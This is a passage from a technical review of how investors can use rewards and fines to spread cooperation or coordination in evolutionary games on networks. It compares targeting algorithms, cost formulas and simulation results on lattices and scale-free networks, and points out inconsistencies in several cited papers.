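| Highest payoff | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.121 |
| Cheapest | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.119 |
| Most links | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.120 |
| IPRO | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Optimum | not computed | 0.063 | 0.116 |

IPRO is within 2% of the optimum where the optimum is known. But degree targeting takes far less computation, and it ties with IPRO in one set and costs only about 3% more in the other two. Random targeting costs between 22% and 96% more than IPRO. Price seems to matter more than reach, since paying the cheapest agent each time works better than paying the one who raises Φ the most.

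Degree targeting probably does well in these simulations partly because a mismatch never causes a loss, so every extra link adds to an agent's payoff or leaves it unchanged. Well-connected A-players therefore tend to earn a lot already and need only a small reward. In the six-agent example, mismatches do cause losses, and the advantage of degree targeting disappears. Networks of the kind simulated also have no very large hubs, so the simulations provide little evidence about scale-free networks.

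Individual rewards were much cheaper than a uniform one, although the saving shrank as the networks grew. Riehl and colleagues had found the opposite trend for agents who choose the best reply to their neighbours instead of imitating them. Their paper *Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks* studies those agents, proves the same guarantee for coordination games and finds that a similar ratio rule is near-optimal.

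### Fixed budgets and mixed populations

The 2017 paper also adapts the algorithm for an investor who wants to convert as many agents as possible on a fixed budget. At each step, the investor ignores agents whose price exceeds the money left, and stops when it can't afford any more. In the six-agent network, a small increase in the budget, from 0.9 to 1.1, raises the number of converted agents from zero to six.

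Sakhaei and colleagues studied this budget problem in 2022, with tests on networks of 100 agents. Their algorithm, iterative number to reward optimization (INRO), replaces Φ with a count of converted agents, so it can be used where no suitable Φ is known, such as in populations of both imitators and best-repliers. The investor pays a best-replier directly to switch, so a mixed network can start with everyone playing B. INRO did about as well as IPRO and came close to the optimum on networks small enough to check. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of agents.

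Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the cheapest set of rewards. Cao (2023), in *Control of networked coordination games*, describes finding it exactly as computationally complex and conjectures that the problem belongs to a class of hard problems. The evidence is firmer for a related problem, finding the smallest group of agents that will convert a network if the investor can fix their behaviour permanently. Riehl and Cao (2017), in *Towards Optimal Control of Evolutionary Games on Networks*, gave a fast approximation for imitators, and Durand, Como and Fagnani designed a randomised search for coordination games. Raineri, Ye and Zino (2025), in *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions*, proved that the problem is NP-complete in a model where actions and opinions influence each other, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also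 showed that the usual guarantee for picking agents one by one does not apply, because an agent can be worth more in combination with others than alone. IPRO and INRO also evaluate one purchase at a time, so they could miss such combinations.

### Hubs that have to be paid directly

Degree targeting looks less attractive when the investor pays agents to adopt a behaviour themselves. Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations*, simulated 1,000 agents on BA networks choosing between an old and a new technology. Each agent has its own preference and also gains from matching its neighbours. If nobody has adopted yet, agent $i$ needs an incentive of

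$$b_i = \omega k_i - \Delta o_i ,$$

where $k_i$ is its degree, $\Delta o_i$ its preference for the new technology and ω the strength of social influence. At ω = 0.5, a neutral agent with ten links costs 5 and one with a hundred links costs 50. The investor pays once, at the start, and agents can later change back.

For each targeting rule, Mittal and colleagues found the smallest intervention that reliably led to 90% adoption. Among the rules that use only the network, paying hubs was cheapest when the population strongly preferred the old technology, and paying poorly connected agents was cheapest when it leaned towards the new one. Over much of this range, it was even cheaper to ignore the network and pay the agents who already liked the new technology most. Hubs influence more agents, but their many neighbours can also lead them to return to the old technology. When they made adoption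 irreversible, targeting hubs became the cheapest option in more cases.

A rule close to IPRO, which pays agents with a high ratio of influence to price, beat the other rules in a considerable share of cases. It did badly in segregated networks, where supporters and opponents of the new technology mostly connect to their own side. In such networks, a cheap agent among the supporters has little effect on the opponents.

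### The Prisoner's Dilemma breaks the condition

In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, with cooperation as A and defection as B, only the first half of the condition holds, because defectors as well as cooperators earn more beside a cooperator. Each agent that the investor converts to cooperation therefore raises the earnings of neighbouring defectors, and other agents may then copy those defectors.

For example, seven agents in a line play C, C, C, D, D, C and C, and the seventh has two more cooperating neighbours. At $b = 1.8$ the seven earn 1, 2, 1, 1.8, 1.8, 1 and 3, and nobody wants to switch. The investor then adds 0.9 to the third agent's payoff, so the fourth agent copies the third and cooperates. The fifth agent, a defector, now has cooperators on both sides, and its payoff doubles to 3.6. The sixth agent had been cooperating because the seventh earned 3, but if the sixth agent's turn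 comes next, it copies the fifth and defects.

The reward has made a cooperator defect, which the theorem rules out for coordination games. The network doesn't settle afterwards. With the sixth agent defecting, the fifth's payoff falls back to 1.8 while the seventh still earns 2, so the sixth returns to cooperation, which raises the fifth's payoff again. If the fourth agent takes its turn then, it goes back to defecting. A reward above 1.6 would keep the fourth agent cooperating, but the sixth would keep switching however much the investor paid.

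An investor could still run these algorithms on a Prisoner's Dilemma, but one simulation would no longer predict the result. A higher reward might convert fewer agents, so the binary search could discard the right answer. A new payment could also undo the effect of an earlier one. Riehl and colleagues thought their guarantees were unlikely to hold if some agents are not coordinating, and later simulations on scale-free networks found that some rewards reduced cooperation. Public goods games like Chen and Perc's have the same problem. Sakhaei and colleagues give an example in which new cooperators raise a defector's payoff, so an imitator that would have cooperated defects instead.

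Aurachman and Punzo (2026), in *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks*, derive incentives for the Prisoner's Dilemma itself on networks of any shape. Their agents can cooperate to any degree $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and the investor continually adjusts a separate incentive $u_i$ for each. The solution exactly reverses the pull towards defection. In simulations with ten agents, it brought all of them close to full cooperation at a lower cost than a constant incentive did. As in the work of Wang and colleagues, the cost measure uses squares, so it is not the amount of money spent.

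The authors report that the best incentive depends on an agent's position in the network, and that some agents should receive rewards while others receive penalties. Their formula does not support this under the condition they state for it, that a certain matrix is invertible. The network terms then cancel and leave

$$u_i = -2\,[\,k x_i + l(1-x_i)\,],$$

where $k$ and $l$ are the payoff differences between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator and against a defector. Both are negative in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so every agent gets a positive incentive. With the payoffs in most of their simulations it equals $3 - x_i$, which is the same for a hub and a leaf that cooperate equally.

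## 2018: paying everyone compared with paying exposed cooperators

To run IPRO or INRO, the investor has to simulate every possible purchase before each payment. Two studies from 2018 examined a simpler scheme with a fixed reward and a rule for when to pay it. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (Han and Tran-Thanh, 2018) modelled a population in which everyone meets everyone, so the investor can base payments only on the number of cooperators. The other study placed agents on a square lattice, where the investor can also see which cooperators have defectors next to them. In one example from the lattice study, paying only these exposed cooperators cost about a tenth as much as paying all cooperators.

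### The smallest sufficient reward

In the fully mixed model, each of $N$ agents plays all the others and its score is its average payoff. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, use the donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give its partner a larger benefit $B$, and a defector gives nothing. If $i$ agents cooperate, a defector earns $iB/(N-1)$ on average. A cooperator earns $(i-1)B/(N-1) - c$, because it gets no benefit from itself. The difference is

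$$\delta = -\left(c + \frac{B}{N-1}\right).$$

This δ (unrelated to Chen and Perc's δ) is a negative number that measures the cooperators' disadvantage. It doesn't depend on how many agents cooperate, and a reward of θ changes it to δ + θ.

At each step, one agent compares its score with another's and may copy the other's behaviour under the Fermi rule, with $\beta = 1/K$. Agents also switch behaviour at random, but the model assumes this is so rare that the population is always uniform when it happens. Each random switch therefore puts a lone cooperator among defectors, or a lone defector among cooperators, and the new behaviour either takes over or dies out before the next random switch.

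Let $\rho_C$ be the probability that a lone cooperator's behaviour takes over, and $\rho_D$ the same for a lone defector. In the long run, everyone cooperates for a share $\rho_C/(\rho_C+\rho_D)$ of the time. Whenever the population is mixed, the number of cooperators is $e^{\beta(\delta+\theta)}$ times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. Multiplying these odds over the $N-1$ mixed states gives

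$$\frac{\rho_C}{\rho_D} = e^{\beta(N-1)(\delta+\theta)} .$$

For a cooperation level of at least ω, this ratio has to be at least $\omega/(1-\omega)$. Taking logarithms and solving for θ gives the smallest sufficient reward:

$$\theta_0 = \frac{1}{(N-1)\beta}\log\frac{\omega}{1-\omega} - \delta .$$

With 100 agents, β = 1, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, δ is −1.02. The investor must pay each cooperator about 1.04 for 90% cooperation and 1.07 for 99%. Nearly all of this offsets the cooperators' disadvantage. The higher target requires only slightly more because even a small advantage builds up over 99 steps.

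A level of 90% here means that everyone cooperates 90% of the time, rather than that 90% of agents cooperate at any one moment.

The reward depends much more on β. At β = 0.1 the two figures are 1.24 and 1.48, and at β = 0.01 they are 3.24 and 5.66, because agents with a low β hardly respond to payoffs and it takes a bigger advantage to sway them. Duong and Han write that θ₀ rises with β for targets above 50%, but it falls under their formula.

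### The cost of a contest

The total cost also depends on how long each contest between the two behaviours lasts and how many agents cooperate in the meantime. Duong and Han take the expected number of steps that the population spends with exactly $i$ cooperators, multiply it by the payment $i\theta$, and add up the results:

$$E_r(\theta) = \frac{\theta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(n_{1,i}+n_{N-1,i}\right) i .$$

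Here $n_{1,i}$ is the expected number of steps with $i$ cooperators in a contest that starts with one cooperator, and $n_{N-1,i}$ is the corresponding number for a contest that starts with one defector. The factor of one half comes from assuming that both starts are equally likely. For fines, $N-i$ replaces the final $i$. The investor pays nothing while the population is uniform, so the formula gives the cost of one contest rather than of a permanent policy.

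Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, write the same cost without the expected step counts, as $N^2\theta/2$ times a weighted average of $N$ constants that depend only on the population size. If the constants are numbered from zero, the weight on constant $j$ is proportional to $e^{j\beta(\theta+\delta)}$, so a larger θ shifts the average towards the later constants. In the example with 100 agents and β = 1, the total cost is about 54,000 for a level of 90% and 55,500 for 99%. The totals are large partly because the investor pays every cooperator at every step, while at most one agent changes its behaviour per step.

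The smallest sufficient reward is not always the cheapest. Duong and Han prove that the total cost always rises with θ when β is below a critical value, but rises, falls and then rises again when β is above it. The critical β is about 3.04 for 50 agents with a benefit of 1.8 and a cost of 1, and about 2.9 in the 100-agent example. The investor should therefore pay θ₀ at β = 1. But at β = 10, θ₀ for a level of 90% is 1.02, and raising the reward to about 1.25 cuts the total cost by about a fifth. The contest ends much sooner with the larger reward because each change is ten times as likely to be towards cooperation as away from it, whereas with the smaller reward the number of cooperators goes up and down almost at random.

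### Stopping payments early

Han and Tran-Thanh also consider an investor who pays cooperators only while there are at most $t$ of them, which is the fully mixed version of POP. The reward then applies in only $t$ of the $N-1$ mixed states, and the smallest sufficient reward becomes

$$\theta_0 = \frac{1}{t}\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\omega}{1-\omega} - (N-1)\delta\right).$$

Halving the threshold doubles the reward needed. In the same game with 100 agents and β = 0.1, a reward of 5 secures 99% cooperation if the threshold is at least 30, while a threshold of only 4 requires a reward of 40. A reward of 1 cannot secure even 50% cooperation at any threshold. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) analyses the extreme case of $t = 1$, where the investor pays only a lone cooperator. At β = 1, securing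 90% cooperation this way would take a reward of about 103. The paper proves that in this case the total cost never falls as the reward θ rises, so the smallest sufficient reward is always the cheapest.

A low threshold can cost more in the end, because defection may return once the payments stop. Han and Tran-Thanh found that an intermediate threshold was cheapest when β was 0.1 or lower. In their example with β = 0.1, cooperation could survive without payment once cooperators made up about 90% of the population. At β = 1, it was cheapest never to stop early. The results differ because, by the formula for the odds, the odds against cooperation over ten unpaid steps are about 2.8 to 1 at β = 0.1, which cooperators can overcome by luck, but about 27,000 to 1 at β = 1.

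### Rewards or fines

In this model, a reward and a fine of the same size have the same effect on behaviour and cost the investor the same per agent, so whichever has fewer targets over the course of the contest is cheaper.

Duong and Han prove that fines cost less than rewards when θ is greater than −δ, which means the incentive more than cancels the cooperators' disadvantage. Rewards cost less when θ is smaller than −δ. If β is below the critical values for both instruments, the investor should use rewards for targets below 50% and fines for targets above 50%.

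In the 100-agent example at β = 1, fines are only about 1% cheaper than rewards for a level of 90%. Even when β is extremely high, the saving at a given θ above −δ is about 16%. Fines then save money only in contests that start with a lone defector. A contest that starts with a lone cooperator costs the same either way, because the population passes through every mixed state on its way to full cooperation.

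Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, drop the assumption that both kinds of contest are equally common. If everyone cooperates most of the time, nearly every contest starts with a lone defector, and the investor can either reward the $N-1$ cooperators or fine the defector. For very high β and a large enough θ, they find that a contest costs $N^2\theta$ with rewards and $N^2\theta/(N-1)$ with fines. With 100 agents, rewards therefore cost 99 times as much as fines. This figure seems more relevant to an investor who wants to maintain cooperation for a long time.

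The cheapest incentive also depends on how many people already cooperate. In *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games*, Wang, Cao and Chen (2023) find that fines are cheaper than rewards if the initial share of cooperators is greater than the share of defectors that the investor will accept at the end. Fines are therefore cheaper for raising cooperation from 20% to 90%, because 20% is more than the 10% who would still defect. Rewards are cheaper for going from 5% to 90%, since fines would mean punishing a large majority for a long time. The rule holds in fully mixed populations and on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Their cost measure squares the spending, but the rule is the same without the squaring.

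*Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2022) shows that combining rewards and fines can achieve the same level of cooperation for less money. In the 2025 paper's version, the investor rewards cooperators while they are the smaller group and fines defectors once defectors are the smaller group. By that paper's formulas, with 100 agents and β close to zero, this costs about 27% as much as using either instrument alone.

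### When the disadvantage varies

The 2025 paper also extends θ₀ to games in which the gap between cooperators and defectors depends on how many agents cooperate. The investor replaces δ with Δ, its average over all the mixed states:

$$\theta_0 = \frac{1}{(N-1)\beta}\log\frac{\omega}{1-\omega} - \Delta, \qquad \Delta=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\delta_k .$$

One of these games is the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice if enough others do it. In the paper's version, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator earns nothing. With ten agents, δ rises from −1.11 when one agent cooperates to 0.67 when nine do, averaging −0.22. At β = 1, a reward of 0.47 secures a level of 90%, even though a lone cooperator still earns less than the defectors around it, because cooperators gain a large enough advantage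 once more agents cooperate.

The exact formula for the cost does not apply to these games, so the authors calculate the cheapest reward numerically. With strong selection, the cost of rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises, falls and rises again as θ increases. In the hawk-dove game, where the best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner, it only rises.

The weak Prisoner's Dilemma from the network studies also belongs to this group. With 100 agents and a temptation of $b = 1.8$, Δ is −0.41, and a reward of 0.44 secures 90% cooperation at β = 1. Cooperators' disadvantage grows as cooperation spreads, because defectors have more cooperators to exploit. A lone defector earns 1.8 per game, compared with about 0.99 for each cooperator.

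### The same game on a lattice

In a fully mixed population, all cooperators are equally exposed to defectors, but on a network, a cooperator's exposure depends on how many of its neighbours defect. *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an investor can save money by paying only the more exposed cooperators.

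Each simulation had 10,000 agents on a 100 × 100 square lattice with joined edges, so every agent had four neighbours. The agents played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with $b = 1.8$, added up their payoffs and revised their behaviour by deterministic imitation. About half cooperated at the start. Each simulation ran for 200 rounds and then for another 50, which supplied the measurements. The results are averages over 50 runs. The investor stopped paying once everyone behaved the same way.

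They compared POP with NEB, whose threshold $n_C$ is a number of cooperating neighbours. With $n_C = 3$, the investor paid every cooperator that had at least one defecting neighbour. With $n_C = 4$, it paid all cooperators, as it did under POP with a threshold of 100%. The table shows the results when the reward was large enough for the more generous versions to work.

| Scheme | Behaviour | Cost per round |
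|---|---|---|
| POP, low threshold | Repeated cycles | Stops and restarts |
| POP, threshold near 100% | Full cooperation | Rises until everyone cooperates |
| NEB, $n_C \le 2$ | Stable mixture | Continues indefinitely |
| NEB, $n_C = 3$ | Full cooperation | Falls until everyone cooperates |

POP needed a threshold above about 85% of the population to reach a high level of cooperation, and one close to 100% to reach full cooperation reliably. Lower thresholds cause cycles because the investor stops paying while some agents still defect. If the threshold is 75% and 80% of agents cooperate, nobody receives a reward. No cooperator can then earn more than 4, while a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 7.2, so all four copy it. Defection spreads until cooperation falls below 75%, and the investor pays every cooperator again until cooperation recovers and the cycle repeats.

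### Where the critical rewards come from

Even a scheme with a generous threshold fails if the reward is too small. Han and colleagues derived the critical values from the last few defectors left on the lattice.

Start with a single defector surrounded by cooperators, and an investor who pays every cooperator. The defector earns $4b$. Each of its neighbours has three cooperating neighbours and earns $3+\theta$. The defector copies one of them if $3+\theta > 4b$, so the reward has to satisfy

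$$\theta > 4b-3 ,$$

or 4.2 when $b = 1.8$. If the reward is slightly too low, the defector survives but does not spread, because its neighbours also have cooperating neighbours that earn $4+\theta$, which is still more than $4b$. The lattice then freezes with isolated defectors scattered across it. Below $4b-4$, or 3.2, the defector's neighbours copy it instead.

The gap to close is 1.05 per game on the lattice (4.2 over four games), compared with 0.81 in a fully mixed population. It is larger because the defector's neighbours on the lattice each lose a quarter of their income to it, whereas a lone defector in a mixed population takes up only a tiny part of each cooperator's interactions.

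If the investor pays only exposed cooperators, a single defector still switches when θ is above $4b-3$. Two defectors that touch diagonally are harder to convert. The payoffs around them are as follows, with the defectors in bold:

$$\begin{matrix}
4 & 3+\theta & 4 & 4\\
3+\theta & \mathbf{4b} & 2+\theta & 4\\
4 & 2+\theta & \mathbf{4b} & 3+\theta\\
4 & 4 & 3+\theta & 4
\end{matrix}$$

At θ = 5.1, the defectors earn 7.2 and the cooperators on the outer sides of the pair earn 8.1, so both defectors start to cooperate. But the two cooperators between them earn only 7.1. Their other neighbours receive no reward and earn 4, so they copy the defectors. In the next round there are again two diagonal defectors, on the opposite corners of the same small square, and they swap places every round from then on. To end this, the investor has to make sure that the cooperators in the middle earn at least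 as much as the defectors. This requires $2+\theta \ge 4b$, or

$$\theta \ge 4b-2 ,$$

which is 5.2 when $b = 1.8$. An investor who pays everyone does not have this problem, because the middle cooperators then have cooperating neighbours that earn $4+\theta$. Rewards for well-protected cooperators thus do serve a purpose, since they give others a successful cooperator to copy. Additional simulations confirmed both critical values for other temptations and population sizes.

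### Fewer recipients at a higher price

Paying only exposed cooperators requires a larger reward, and at first it costs more than paying every cooperator. When a random half of the agents cooperate, only one cooperator in sixteen has four cooperating neighbours, so nearly all cooperators are exposed. The investor would spend about 24,400 in the first round at a reward of 5.2, compared with 21,000 for paying every cooperator 4.2.

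Paying only exposed cooperators saves money later on. When one defector is left, only four cooperators are exposed, and the investor spends 20.8 in that round, while paying all 9,999 cooperators would cost about 42,000. When Han and colleagues set each scheme's reward the same small amount above its critical value, targeting exposed cooperators was always much cheaper. For rewards between 4.2 and 5.2, however, it is cheaper to pay everyone, because this eliminates the defectors and the investor can then stop paying.

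The advantage also held under stochastic imitation. With $K = 0.3$ and θ = 3, both schemes reached full cooperation, but the total cost was 2.2 × 10⁵ for NEB with $n_C = 3$ and 2.1 × 10⁶, nearly ten times as much, for paying every cooperator. These figures come from one typical run, but the paper reports similar results for other values of $K$.

A reward of 3 would have been too small under deterministic imitation. With some randomness, a lone defector next to cooperators who earn 6 will usually convert one neighbour at a time instead of all four at once. The two defectors then earn only 5.4 each, less than the cooperators around them, and both may start cooperating. The lattice can so leave patterns that would otherwise repeat forever, but it takes longer to reach full cooperation. This delay is especially expensive for an investor who pays everyone, because almost the whole population is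 cooperating while the last defectors remain.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the lattice simulations under deterministic imitation in 2025 and found the same pattern. POP succeeded only at thresholds very close to 100%, and NEB cost less with $n_C = 3$. They also found that the cheapest reward does not maximise social welfare.

### Paying according to observed payoffs

Han and colleagues tested two further schemes for an investor who can see what each agent earns, for example from income records. Under NEB-i, the investor pays cooperators whose highest-earning neighbour is a defector that earns more than they do. Each receives the difference plus a small amount ε, which is enough to stop them from defecting. Around a single defector, the investor makes four payments of just over 4.2, spending about 16.8 instead of the 20.8 required with a fixed reward of 5.2.

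NEB-ii adds a second payment to win over neighbouring defectors. A defector may ignore a well-paid cooperator if it has an even richer defector on its other side, so the investor raises the cooperator's payoff above the richer defector's as well. The prices in IPRO are based on the same comparison, but under NEB-ii the investor pays wherever the rule applies.

Both schemes were slightly cheaper than NEB with $n_C = 3$, and NEB-ii was the cheaper of the two. The improvement is small considering how much more the investor needs to know. A fixed reward already works well on a lattice because no defector can earn more than $4b$, so one amount is enough everywhere. A defecting hub in a scale-free network can earn many times $4b$, and Cimpeanu and colleagues later tested whether local targeting still has an advantage there.

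## 2019 to 2023: paying hubs to cooperate in scale-free networks

In 2019, Cimpeanu and colleagues tested POP, NEB and NI on scale-free networks, and their 2023 paper repeated the tests with stochastic imitation. Paying only hubs worked poorly in BA networks, which have little clustering. Some rewards there left fewer cooperators than no reward, which had not happened on the lattice or in fully mixed populations. In DMS networks, which have just as many hubs but much more clustering, far smaller payments were enough to promote cooperation.

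The game is again the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with $b = 1.8$ and summed payoffs. Under deterministic imitation, 5,000 agents play for up to 75 rounds, and under stochastic imitation, 2,000 agents play for 500 rounds. A random half of the agents cooperate at first, and the level of cooperation is an average over the last 25 rounds. The authors generated ten networks of each type and ran every combination of scheme, threshold and reward 30 times on each network, or 300 times per type.

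### Cooperators already hold the hubs

NI is similar to a company's practice of paying social media influencers. In Barabási–Albert (BA) networks with deterministic imitation, most combinations of $c_I$ and θ had almost no effect.

Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute this to the defectors' position in the network. By the time a BA network settles, its hubs cooperate, and the remaining defectors survive in stable pockets around poorly connected agents. Manfredi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the public goods game, where the hubs come to cooperate and a minority of low-degree defectors may remain.

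Such a pocket might be a defector with three neighbours, all cooperating leaves. Each leaf has one other link, to a cooperating hub that earns 60. The defector earns 5.4, and each leaf earns 1, from the hub. The leaves keep cooperating because the hub is their richest neighbour. The defector keeps defecting because it has no link to the hub and earns more than the leaves. If the investor raises the hub's payoff from 60 to 65, or to 600, nobody changes behaviour. A reward of more than 4.4 for the leaves would convert the defector, but leaves don't qualify under NI unless the threshold is close to zero.

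With $j$ leaves of this kind around the defector, the reward must exceed $1.8j - 1$, which is 0.8 for one leaf and 17 for ten. This may be why the 2019 paper recommends either very low or extremely high rewards in BA networks, combined with a POP threshold above 90%. Very low rewards remove the weakest pockets of defection cheaply, but a few defectors remain until the reward is very large. The threshold must be that high because cooperation settles at around 90% without any payments, and a POP investor with a lower threshold would then pay nobody.

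The degree distribution that Dorogovtsev and colleagues derived gives a rough idea of how few agents NI covers. The figures below are estimates for a network of 5,000 agents whose largest degree is 140.

| Threshold $c_I$ | Links needed | Agents covered | Their share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 84 | about 4 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 42 | about 17 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 14 | about 140 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 7 | about 540 | 38% |
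| 0.02 | 3 | about 2,500 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 2 | all 5,000 | 100% |

The largest degree varies between networks. If the largest degree were 200, a threshold of 0.6 would cover about two agents, 0.1 about 70 and 0.05 about 270. Only cooperators receive the reward, so at the start the investor pays about half of the agents covered.

At any threshold of 0.1 or higher, NI leaves out at least 97% of the population. The 2019 paper reports that cooperation in BA networks rose only with a very low threshold, which also includes poorly connected cooperators. NI then no longer targets hubs specifically, and it costs about as much as paying everyone.

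### How a larger reward can reduce cooperation

Defecting hubs tend to lose their advantage because their neighbours copy them, leaving them nobody to exploit. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that a moderate reward can interrupt this process. It is too small to convert a group of defectors but large enough for some cooperators to survive among them, so the hubs still have someone to exploit.

For example, suppose a defecting hub has five cooperating neighbours and everyone else in the network cooperates. Four of the neighbours are leaves, each with one other link, to a partner who earns 3 in total. The fifth neighbour, the gateway, earns 2 from two other cooperators. One of these earns so much that the gateway always copies it, so the gateway never defects. The defecting hub earns 9.

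Without a reward, the four leaves copy the hub because it earns more than their partners. In the next round the hub earns only 1.8, all of it from the gateway. The gateway still earns 2, so the hub copies it and cooperates. The leaves also earn 1.8 in that round, while their partners earn 2, so the leaves go back to cooperating. After two rounds everyone cooperates, and the investor has paid nothing.

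If the investor pays every cooperator 6.5, the partners have 9.5, which is more than the hub's 9, so the leaves copy them and keep cooperating. But the hub has no link to the partners. Its best-paid neighbour is the gateway, with 8.5, so it keeps defecting. It earns 9 in every later round because the reward keeps the neighbours it exploits cooperating.

| Reward | Hub | Leaf | Partner | Gateway | Result |
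|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Everyone cooperates after two rounds |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Everyone cooperates after two rounds |
| 6.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | The hub defects indefinitely |
| 7.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | Everyone cooperates after one round |

In this arrangement, a defecting hub with $j$ cooperating neighbours survives if θ is between $1.8j - 3$ and $1.8j - 2$. The harmful range is 4.2 to 5.2 for a hub with four cooperating neighbours and 15 to 16 for one with ten. A scale-free network has hubs of many sizes, so a middling reward is likely to protect some defecting hubs whatever its exact value. On a lattice, where everyone has four neighbours, an investor can avoid protecting defectors by making θ large enough for the worst case.

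The hub in this example only survives, but in the simulations defection also spread. Cooperators next to a defecting hub with a steady income can start copying it if they have no richer cooperator to copy, and defection then spreads to larger groups that had been cooperating. Cimpeanu describes large clusters of defectors that collapse once they run out of cooperators to exploit. Cooperation then recovers, and the cycle begins again. Riehl and colleagues proved that rewards never backfire in coordination games, but these cycles show that they can in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

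The 2023 paper illustrates the cycles with a BA network under POP, at θ = 5 and a threshold of 80%. Some runs with these settings reached full cooperation, while others were still cycling when the simulation ended at round 75. According to the 2019 paper, many of the cycles would have ended in full cooperation after about 250 rounds, so part of the measured loss comes from stopping early. But with these settings the investor pays up to 20,000 a round (5 to each of up to 4,000 agents), so 250 rounds could cost up to 5 million.

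The two papers differ on whether NI can backfire in this way. In the 2019 paper, thresholds of about 0.1 with small to intermediate rewards lowered cooperation in BA networks. In the 2023 paper, Cimpeanu and colleagues write that NI never leads to the exploitation of cooperators. That cannot be true for every threshold, because at $c_I = 0$ NI is identical to POP or NEB with a threshold of 1, and they also find that such inclusive schemes do harm when the reward is too small.

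The plots in the 2019 paper also show harm under NI, where cooperation in BA networks falls to roughly 75% at the worst settings. With NI and NEB combined at $c_I = 0.05$, cooperation stays between about 91% and 93%. But at the most generous NEB threshold, the combined scheme is identical to NI alone at $c_I = 0.05$. If the plot includes that threshold, the harm probably comes from values of $c_I$ below 0.05, where the number of eligible agents rises steeply, and not from 0.1 itself. An investor who pays only real hubs in a BA network therefore seems to risk little, mainly because the payments have so little effect.

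### The schemes under deterministic imitation

The scales of the 2019 plots show roughly how much the results varied across all the thresholds and rewards.

| Scheme | Cooperation, BA | Highest cost, BA | Cooperation, DMS | Highest cost, DMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP | 75–100% | 4 million | 60–100% | 0.3 million |
| NEB | 70–100% | 3 million | 60–100% | 2 million |
| NI | 75–95% | 4 million | 60–100% | 5 million |
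| NEB with NI at 0.05 | 91–93% | 1 million | 60–90% | 1 million |

The costs are not fully comparable, because the plots cover different ranges of the reward θ. The DMS plot for POP stops at θ = 5. The BA plot must include values above 10, because a total of 4 million for 5,000 agents over 75 rounds would otherwise be impossible.

NEB had the widest range of harmful settings in BA networks, but it was also the scheme most likely to bring full cooperation. Cimpeanu and colleagues needed a large reward to achieve this, and a threshold close to 1 so that even cooperators with few defecting neighbours qualified. Such cooperators often need the smallest reward to out-earn a neighbouring defector. A defector with ten cooperating neighbours earns 18. A neighbouring leaf that earns 1 would need a reward of more than 17 to out-earn it. A neighbour with ten links, nine of them to cooperators, already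 earns 9 and would need only a little over 9, but it qualifies only if the threshold is at least 0.9. Larger rewards also reduced the total cost in some cases, because the network reached full cooperation sooner.

Successful rewards in BA networks were often orders of magnitude larger than those on the lattice, because large defecting hubs earn so much more than their neighbours. The researchers avoided solutions that cost too much per round, reasoning that no real institution could afford them. Their conclusion that full cooperation is very difficult to achieve in BA networks therefore depends partly on what an investor can plausibly spend.

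In DMS networks without payments, the result depends heavily on whether the hubs start as cooperators or defectors. If the oldest agents, which have the most links, start as defectors, defection is likely to take over quickly. But under POP, even a minimal reward at any point in the decline of cooperation led to full cooperation. Payments made while more than half the agents were cooperating added to the cost but achieved almost nothing.

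The investor can therefore wait until cooperation falls below a threshold, such as 10%, before paying. It then pays nothing in runs where cooperation succeeds unaided, and never pays more than 500 agents in a round in the others. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that overeager payments could cost several orders of magnitude more than payments used as a last resort. This policy would achieve little in a BA network, because cooperation settles far above such a threshold and the investor would never pay to convert the last defectors.

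Clustering probably helps so much because cooperators around a hub can earn from each other, though neither paper works out the reason in detail. Suppose a defecting hub has two cooperating neighbours left and earns 3.6 from them. If they have no other cooperating neighbours, each earns nothing, and the investor has to pay more than 3.6 to lift either of them above the hub. If they are linked to each other, as neighbours of a hub in a DMS network often are, each already earns 1, and a reward just above 2.6 is enough. Once the hub cooperates, it earns 2 from the pair. A defecting leaf whose only cooperating neighbour is the hub earns less, 1.8, so it copies the hub.

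NEB also achieved high cooperation in DMS networks at nearly all settings, and it was cheapest with low or intermediate thresholds. The investor did best on the lattice by including cooperators with just one defecting neighbour, but in DMS networks it could save money by supporting only those with many defecting neighbours. The 2019 paper recommends very low thresholds, but the 2023 paper warns against exceedingly low ones. Intermediate thresholds with insufficient rewards again had the problem of keeping exploited cooperators alive.

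For NI in DMS networks, the 2019 paper contradicts itself. It recommends a threshold of about 0.6 with low rewards as a cost-effective way to ensure full cooperation, but then reports that anything more than a minimal threshold brought no improvement except at extremely high rewards. It also reports that larger rewards promoted defection at all but low thresholds, and that NI never reduced cooperation in DMS networks. Those last two claims are compatible if larger rewards produced less cooperation than smaller ones, but at least as much as no reward.

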